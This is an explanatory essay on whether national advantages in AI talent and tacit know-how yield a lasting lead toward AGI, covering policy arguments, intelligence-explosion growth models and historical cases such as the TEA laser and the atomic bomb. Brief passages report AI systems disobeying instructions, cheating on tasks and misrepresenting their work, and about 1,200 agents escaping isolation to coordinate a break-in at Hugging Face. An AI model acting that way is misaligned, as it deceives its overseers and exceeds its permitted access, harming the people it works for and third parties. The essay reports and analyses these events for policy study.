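# Whether national advantages in AI talent and know-how give a lasting edge in reaching AGI and superintelligence

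## What the claim is and who makes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all of that work. Some governments, AI companies and strategists hold that the first country to reach these levels, and any allies it brings along, will have an advantage that nobody else can undo. One version of the claim is about chips and another is about people. In the second, few teams know how to build the most advanced systems, those teams work in a few countries, and their knowledge is slow to copy.

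Definitions of AGI differ enough to change who would count as first. *An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Kannegieter (2024), in a critique of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reports a looser definition of AGI as AI that automates complex knowledge work at or above the human level. R. David Edelman of MIT, speaking on Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), doubted that anyone will notice the day AGI arrives, and thought one could argue that a form of it already exists. If he is right, it will be hard to establish who was "the first to reach AGI". It is safer to read the claim as one about lag, the calendar time a follower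 needs to reach a level the leader has already reached, and to ask whether the lag grows or shrinks as the systems improve.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Its developer needs training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), data, algorithms and people. *The Weakest Link*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds energy to this list and argues that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. The data needed differ by stage of training. Pretraining, which gives a model its general knowledge, takes trillions of raw tokens (fragments of text). Fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, takes millions of curated examples. Reinforcement learning, which builds advanced reasoning, takes millions of tasks with solutions, or interactive environments where the model can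 practise.

Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. RAND, an American policy research institute, reports that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Those gains come from people, whom ARI divides into research scientists, who devise methods; research engineers, who build the software for fast experiments; data centre engineers, who keep thousands of chips working together; and product engineers, who turn a model into something the public can use. ARI considers the concentration of elite research scientists arguably the most important talent factor, because a few teams, such as the one behind Google's Transformer, changed the direction of the field.

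### What know-how consists of

Know-how is everything a team must know to build a frontier model, whether or not it is written down. Much of it is written down as code, model designs, data recipes, and scaling laws (equations that predict how performance rises with compute and data). A competent outsider with the files could use most of this written material.

Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that people learn by doing and pass on mainly by working together. One example is knowing which experiments failed. Laboratories tend to publish what worked, if they publish at all, so a newcomer repeats failures that the incumbent's staff remember. Another example is knowing how to rescue a faltering training run. A large run can take months, and partway through it the model's error can jump for no obvious reason. Someone then has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy, drop some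 data or lower the learning rate, and a wrong guess wastes expensive compute. People who have worked on several such runs should guess better.

Some of a laboratory's know-how belongs to no single person. It lies in the division of labour, shared tools, and habits for deciding which small results deserve a large training run. A rival that hires three of the laboratory's engineers gets their skills but not the arrangement that made them productive.

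RAND points out that a company can keep a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) on a few secured servers, whereas algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. This makes the insights hard to guard, and presumably also hard to steal in full.

The version of the claim about people depends on how hard their skills and knowledge are to transfer, and Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of an American lead, thinks they are not very hard to transfer. In a note to *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he divides know-how into two layers. The lower layer is the engineering skill for large training runs. He agrees that these runs are delicate and require tacit knowledge, but he expects Chinese laboratories to have this skill without anyone's help because they already train large models. The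 upper layer is the algorithmic recipe, which he says could pass to a rival in a one-hour call. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he draws a comparison with quantitative trading firms. People at these firms have told him that an hour's talk with a competitor would wipe out their firm's edge, yet the firms keep their secrets. A lead can therefore last even when the knowledge is easy to pass on, provided its owners can keep it secret. This claim needs different evidence from the claim that the knowledge is hard to copy.

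### The argument in five steps

Nobody quoted here sets out the full argument in one place. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Few teams can run the whole process that yields a frontier model. Newcomers who have money and chips and still arrive years late would support this. Newcomers who draw level quickly would count against it. Aschenbrenner recalls that Google looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. (Google was hardly a beginner, so the case tells us little about anyone else.)
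2. What these teams know does not travel easily. The best support would be cases in which a follower held the documents and still needed the people, or a lasting gap between developers with equal compute. Fast copying after a publication, a theft or a single hire would refute it.
3. The teams sit in a few countries and will stay there. Counts of researchers show where people work today. They cannot show what a new visa rule or a better offer would do, and for that one needs natural experiments, in which an outside event such as an expulsion separates cause from coincidence.
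4. The first to reach AGI gains faster than others can catch up, chiefly because its AI systems take over the work of AI research. Nobody has yet observed this in full, so the evidence consists of formal models and the trend in lags. A lag that holds steady or shrinks while AI does more of the research would tell against it.
5. Partners share in the gain. Past partnerships from which junior members came away with working technology, or with people able to build it, would support this. A leader that kept the essential part to itself, or cut its partners off in a quarrel, would refute it. Edelman says that fear of a cut-off dominated what he heard at the Munich Security Conference: European governments worry that Washington could shut off AI services on which their companies depend.

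One step can fail while the others hold. If know-how spreads easily, a country could still lead for years by owning most of the chips, though its lead would owe little to talent. A country could also have all the best teams and get only a comfortable head start, if reaching AGI does not help the leader pull further ahead. The claim that national talent gives a lasting edge is more demanding, because all of the first four steps must hold.

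### The main statements

The usual name for a lead that ends the contest, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used it for a technological lead so large that its holder could take control of the whole world. Bostrom wrote about projects more than about nations, and he argued that the faster a system passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the less likely a second project is to be close behind. Researchers at Forethought argue that after a large enough intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI speeds up AI research), the first AGI project could grow into a de facto world government. They conclude that a coalition of democracies should build AGI together, under explicitly interim arrangements, and that countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits.

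Aschenbrenner turned the idea into a case for American policy. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what such a gap means in battle, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, even against nuclear deterrents, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. The Gulf War shows that a gap of decades in fielded weapons can win a war, but not that a two-year lead in AI would produce such a gap. That also depends on factories, testing and the limits of science. Aschenbrenner grants that these frictions could slow progress, but does not think they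 would protect a military without superintelligence for more than a few years.

He argues that the United States must protect its algorithmic secrets. He estimates that by the time of AGI they will be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, whereas he thinks export controls on chips raise Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold. The 10- to 100-fold figure is a projection. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, which agrees with RAND's estimate of threefold, and that American laboratories keep all their advances secret for several years. They were not doing so in 2024, when he wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens at a given laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to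 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety's sake. With a lead of two years rather than two months, he argues, the United States could stop for six months to check its systems. In his plan, once its victory is clear, it would offer China and others noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against proliferation. By September 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gives him a financial stake in people believing his forecast as well as a reason to have thought hard about it.

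Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and credited the idea to a RAND draft. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the plan is for allied countries to scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian states could then turn to liberal democracy and receive AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military.

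By 2026 Amodei's tone had darkened. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it deeply unclear whether existing political systems have the maturity for such power, but he still supported the coalition. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Under its proposal, coalition members would get free exchange of chips and chipmaking equipment, compatible safety standards, faster spread of AI's economic benefits, and mutual defence. They would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who would make his offer to rivals once the United States is sure to win, Amodei wants to draw countries in along the way and hopes the entire world will eventually join.

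Amodei does not include training methods or researchers among the things to share. A member would get hardware, products and protection, but would depend for models on the countries with the leading laboratories. He also credits export controls as a major contributor to America's lead. Aschenbrenner relies on secrecy and Amodei largely on chips, so neither of the two most influential advocates of a democratic lead bases it on know-how that is hard to copy. Amodei also runs Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories that his policies would hold back. The company endorses strict chip controls and measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

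### How the race reached Washington

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. It cites a New Yorker report that in the same year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep up. One official later judged this a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for much more military spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT was released a month later, the belief spread among officials that AGI was near, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever had it first would hold a decisive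 strategic advantage.

The Trump administration still called AI a "race" but changed what winning meant. Several of its advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. That is a reason to sell chips abroad, whereas the Biden view was a reason to withhold them. Companies have also used the word "race" to argue against regulation, as in the 2024 campaign to stop a safety bill in California. Transformer's account of this history is critical, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the organisations it credits with shaping Biden's policy. The history explains why officials can agree that America must win and still disagree about what to do, but it has no bearing on whether a lead would last.

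### Sabotage, and the dispute over whether there is a race

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no state could gain a monopoly without rivals interfering. Rivals would see the attempt as a threat to their survival, whether it succeeded or its makers lost control of the system, and they could stop it by means ranging from cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. The result would be a standoff like nuclear deterrence, which the three call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Two of them had done much to popularise the race. Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission, and Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling the new president that America must win the AI war.

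This objection is compatible with most of the five steps. A country could have the best teams, and know-how that nobody can copy, and still fail to turn them into dominance because others will act to stop it. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, writing in a footnote that there will be a big incentive to disable enemy clusters in the limited window before someone gains a permanent lead. He concludes that the lead must be large and the deal quick. The disagreement is about whether rivals could see the decisive moment coming and whether sabotage would delay the leader long enough to matter. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a forum essay, argues that people will probably recognise the moment only in hindsight. If so, deterrence has no clear threshold to enforce, and a frightened state might strike too early. The essay proposes a shared programme under multilateral oversight.

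Others think the race story helps create the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essays make armed rivalry more likely by describing it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente works against American security, whatever one's ethics or politics, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a committee of Congress that China is mostly running races other than the one to AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He said the Chinese government wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines such as robots. Spending plans fit this account, with Alibaba planning to spend about $53 billion over three years and four American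 companies planning $650 billion for 2026 alone. Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI. Transformer adds that the blueprint for China's national AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would need.

That is good evidence about Chinese policy in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Aschenbrenner claimed only that Beijing would mobilise if it came to believe in AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already name AGI as an aim, and Chan himself likens China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. A country can also pull irreversibly ahead of others that were not competing with it. Chan and Edelman are really disputing where power comes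 from. Edelman thinks it comes from the spread of AI through an economy, a view that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built into a general theory. On that view, it matters much less when a laboratory reaches AGI.

Yet when the podcast's host asked which country was better placed to lead in AI innovation, Edelman chose the United States and gave talent as his first reason. He said the core technical staff of the frontier companies come from all over the world and want to do their research in America. He called that a resource the country could squander.

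## Models of when a lead lasts

The fourth step of the argument is that the first country to reach AGI will then advance faster than others can catch up. Amodei made this point in 2025, writing that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Economists have modelled how research effort turns into better algorithms, and what happens when AI supplies that effort. Their models mostly describe one laboratory, or treat the whole field as one, so applying them to competition between countries requires adding a rival.

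### The growth equation

Most of the models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it like this:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology. In the simplest versions it is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice the work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises, R is research effort, and the constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as A rises. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training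 data, and these can't be repeated.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology, δ × R^λ / A^β. If the staff stays the same size, R is constant while A^β keeps rising, so progress slows. Laboratories have avoided this slowdown by hiring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

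Now suppose that AI systems can do all the research. The researchers are then copies of a model running on a fixed stock of chips, and when efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many copies. R is therefore proportional to A, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every advance speeds up the next one. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β, the return to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built Forethought's 2025 study of a software intelligence explosion around this number.

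Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months, which is RAND's figure for the years to 2023. If β is 0.5, r is 2, and the next three doublings take about 5.7, 4 and 2.8 months. If β is 1.5, r is two-thirds, and they take about 11, 16 and 23 months, even though AI does all of the research in both cases. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an intelligence explosion need not follow once a machine can design better machines, if ideas become harder to find fast enough. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that it would "unquestionably" follow.

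Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on their analysis. It calculates that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation. The first author is Alan Chan of the research centre GovAI, not the Kyle Chan who testified to Congress. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so it is not an independent check on the Forethought approach. The paper describes the data as limited and the assumptions as stylised.

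### Below the threshold, probably

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial automation of 2026 is already enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without extra people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

One quantity is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Another is how strongly better algorithms raise the capability of the resulting model, which they put at about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The last is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they instead calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on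 the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues take the most generous figure available. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown any gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points comes to 9% per point, compounded. They consider even this too high, because engineers overrate the help they get and because research also needs chips, so output rises by less than the engineers' productivity.

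I would not lean hard on the comparison of 9% with 15%, since the threshold moves with the estimate of algorithmic progress. 

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list Ho's estimate that the whole process of building a model becomes ten times more efficient each year. If efficiency grows at that rate and inputs still triple, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the generous 9%. The return has also been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the value of the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could become so in the near future.

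Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run more copies of the same AI researcher, but more copies don't help with tasks the AI cannot do. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the work that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. An intelligence explosion requires a return above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour must cover more and more tasks. The central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, so the model gives little indication of whether to expect one.

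### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic reports that AI completes a growing share of the company's research and development autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work. The company measured its own work, used its own models to make the ratings, and sells the product it was rating. The figure is also a share of work, not a gain in speed. If AI takes over the quarter of the work that was quickest to do, research hardly accelerates.

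Other measures have the same weakness to varying degrees. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025, and that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Line counts are easy to inflate, however. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies don't give up scarce chips without a reason, so this is better evidence that AI is useful in research, though it doesn't show how useful.

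Chan and colleagues also report that the systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Seven months, worked through

Suppose that a leading country is seven months ahead when AI triples the pace of its research. The tripling is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records.

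If a leader's research triples in pace at a certain level of capability, and a follower reaches that level seven months later, the leader will by then have made as much further progress as it would have made in 21 months at the old pace. If the follower then triples its pace too, it stays seven calendar months behind for good, and the gap in capability stays at 21 months of old-pace progress, three times what it was before the leader sped up.

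If the follower has less compute and manages only 1.5 times the old pace, it falls further behind. A year later the leader is at 57 and the follower at 18, a gap of 39. The calendar lag, measured by how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, has grown from seven months to 13. If the leader instead pauses for six months at the threshold while an equally equipped follower carries on, its lead shrinks to one month. The table gives the position one year after the follower reaches the threshold, and also includes the case where the leader pauses but has more compute.

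| Case | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap (old-pace months) | Lag (calendar months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both triple their pace | 57 | 36 | 21 | 7 |
| Follower reaches only 1.5 times the old pace | 57 | 18 | 39 | 13 |
| Leader pauses for six months, both triple | 39 | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Leader pauses for six months, follower reaches 1.5 times | 39 | 18 | 21 | 7 |

In the last case, the leader gives up six months of its lead and regains them within a year. A country with a large advantage in compute can therefore recover from a pause that would erase the lead of a country whose only advantage is an early start.

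If λ is 1, a follower with half the leader's compute would move at half the leader's pace. If λ is 0.5, so that extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, the follower would move at half the pace with only a quarter of the compute. Heavy duplication therefore helps the country with fewer chips.

The example keeps the faster pace fixed. If r is above 1, the pace keeps rising, and the capability gap widens even when both countries have the same chips and the lag stays at seven months. Software has limits, however, and the follower catches up seven months after the leader reaches them. Before then, the leader is far stronger than a seven-month lead suggests, but its advantage is temporary unless it uses that time to do something with lasting effects. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires both the large lead and this use of it.

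*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, applies this reasoning to countries. Its fictional American company automates its research in stages, each of which multiplies the pace, until a lead of only months over a Chinese rival appears to determine whether the company controls superintelligence. By the same conversion as in the table, a three-month lag at ten times the old pace equals 30 months of work at the old pace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also concludes from the scenario that a leak of model weights can eliminate the lead a developer was counting on for safety.

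The forecasts behind the scenario moved later during 2025 and part of the way back in April 2026, when the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete at 4 to 4.5 months. A later date alone does not change the value of a lead, but slower acceleration reduces it, because each month of lag then produces a smaller gap in capability.

### What becomes of human talent

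A national advantage in researchers matters only while researchers are what limits progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The frontier companies now employ thousands. A country that then attracted another thousand excellent people would add 0.1% or less to its research workforce. Talent might have determined which country reached that point first, but keeping the lead would then depend mostly on chips.

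Tadepalli's model gives a less simple answer. The standard equation adds all research effort into one total, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI. So the model treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, with one task a poor replacement for another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and AI labour is unlimited, research can reach at most

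L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, describes how easily one task stands in for another. With α at one half, the ceiling is about six times what the humans could do alone. With α at 26%, it is only about twice. (Anthropic's 26% is not quite the same thing as α, since it counts the work AI does and not the work AI could do.)

L multiplies the whole expression, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the ceiling. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and AI labour amounts to a thousand times the human staff, the formula for research capacity implies that one additional person adds as much as about 140 did before automation, because people are the scarce input in everything the laboratory does. That lasts until AI can do about 99.9% of the tasks, when a human researcher becomes just one more worker among a thousand. On this account,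 automation makes human experts much more valuable until rather late in the process and then nearly irrelevant, so national talent would matter most during the approach to AGI and least after it.

The model treats all researchers as equal, so it cannot show that the best few matter more than the rest. Whether they do depends on which tasks AI masters last. It is not safe to assume that the last will be research taste, the judgement about which ideas deserve an experiment, though that is a common guess. In Anthropic's own comparison of people and models on choosing the next step in research, Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had language models attempt four research projects and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

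### Whether chips can stand in for people

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far compute and research labour can replace each other. They looked at how laboratories responded as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If laboratories shifted strongly towards chips, the two are substitutes, and if they kept the mix about the same, the two are complements, which are needed together. The elasticity of substitution is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, and at 0 more of one is useless without more of the other. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

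Their basic model estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means compute and researchers can easily replace each other. A second model assumes that researchers must test ideas near the scale of the largest models, so it measures compute by the number of such experiments a laboratory can run. Each experiment takes more compute as frontier models grow. This model's estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a negative value makes no economic sense. A software intelligence explosion is possible with a fixed stock of chips under the first estimate, while under the second, even a million automated researchers would be limited by the few experiments those chips could run.

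The data are not good enough to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%, a ratio of nine to one. A wrong ratio does no harm in Whitfill and Wu's method as long as the true ratio was constant. But estimates for one company in one year differ 27-fold, so nobody can be confident that the ratio was constant across four companies and a decade.

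How much national talent matters depends on whether researchers can substitute for chips. If they can, a country with gifted researchers and few chips can keep up by designing better experiments, at least until AI automates research; otherwise, it falls behind despite its talent. Once AI does the research, a shortage of chips is a disadvantage in either case, because AI researchers also run on chips.

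### Spending a lead on safety

A lead can allow time for safety checks. Aschenbrenner's six-month stop for such checks corresponds to the third row of the table if he is wrong about America's advantage in compute and the fourth if he is right. The reasons for such a stop became more concrete in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues fear that people will lose both the chance and the skill to notice such problems as they become less involved in AI research.

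In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic cannot take the other two steps alone, as the worked example shows. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its domestic rivals. If all American laboratories slow down together, none loses ground to another, but the country loses a month of its lead for every month of pause. The lead stays at seven months only if Chinese laboratories slow down as well.

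This requires a way to check compliance. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and tools for verifying that the parties to an agreement keep to those limits. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except one it favours.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the opposite policy, in which countries drop safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that leads in AI vanish within months, so a country that gives up its rules for speed makes a permanent sacrifice for a temporary gain. His evidence comes from a period in which people did nearly all the research, and it does not rule out that a short lead would become valuable if its holder crossed the threshold first. If he is right that leads are short, that also limits how much safety work a leader can do before others catch up.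 A country that is seven months ahead can spend six months on safety work only once. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the work needs calendar time and how much AI can speed up.

### The assumptions that carry the result

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden base their forecast on four main inputs: the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, the return r, the distance to the limits of software, and the loss from running many researchers in parallel. The last three are properties of the technology, so they would be the same for two countries at the same level. The initial speed-up can differ, since it depends on how many AI researchers each country can run. In models of this type, a lasting difference between countries after automation comes mainly from compute, while an advantage in know-how gives a head start measured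 in months.

The examples also assume that nobody copies or steals anything. A follower that obtains the leader's methods shortens its lag, however fast it progresses on its own. How much it gains depends on whether the methods work at its scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best methods help only in very large training runs, a country with few chips gains little from them. By the same logic, if a leader's stock of chips stopped growing, its new algorithms would become less and less useful, and automated research would stall.

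Training time is another constraint. A frontier training run can take three months or more, so about two fit in seven months. AI researchers that think a hundred times faster do not speed up a run by the same factor, although they may find ways to improve a model without retraining it.

The feedback also has to stay within software. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. If progress also needs better chips and more factories, they expect the gains to spread across many countries and industries. The countries that supply those industries would then have bargaining power.

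Finally, AI that improves itself gives a broad lead only if it is also good at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broad skills an economy depends on. A leader could then be years ahead in designing algorithms but only months ahead in running a factory or an army. Cyberwarfare may be the exception because it is almost entirely digital. Chan and colleagues use it as their example when they warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

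## Case histories of technologies that were hard to copy

Models of AI progress treat a follower's lag behind the leader as an input, but its length depends partly on how easily know-how spreads. Sociologists and historians have found several cases in which a follower had the documents but still needed people with experience of the technology, although in most of these cases the follower also lacked something else.

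### The TEA laser

In early 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory built a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, roughly double the pressure anyone else could manage. The equipment for the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler of its two versions could build another in a few days.

The laboratory kept both versions secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. They all learned through visits and telephone calls with a laboratory that already had a working laser. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, a person moved between laboratories for a long stay. Two of his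 respondents described attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

Some of this was concealment, as scientists answered their visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the builders could not have passed on everything even if they had wanted to, because they did not know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. The source laboratory also supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked.

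But the delay was modest. Collins reckons that the laboratory struggling with the electrodes could have saved perhaps six months by asking its neighbours. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians on the second, more complex version, although they seem not to have thought of the simpler one. The need for tacit knowledge hardly slowed the strongest groups, though it did hold back the weaker ones. Collins concedes that the case probably suits his thesis unusually well, since the field was so new that few scientists had learned the relevant skills in their training. By 1974 two or three firms were selling the laser, so a laboratory that only wanted to use one could buy it.

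### The atomic bomb

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Its lead depended on scarce plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the skill to make a weapon from them. Physicists expected the weapon to be easy to make. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the rest would be obvious once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems such as casting high explosive without bubbles or cracks.

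The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of the skill of designing nuclear weapons was tacit. Their chapter in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, a version of the same study, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. One said a newcomer took five years to become useful. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and could not do it. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

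Skill that so few people hold can die with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, a later team would have to reinvent the bomb even if it had all the documents. The testing moratorium that began in 1958 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Senior designers left, their juniors came to trust the computer programs, and a test after the moratorium showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their warheads. Many of the interviewees were resisting a permanent test ban, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to defend the programs.

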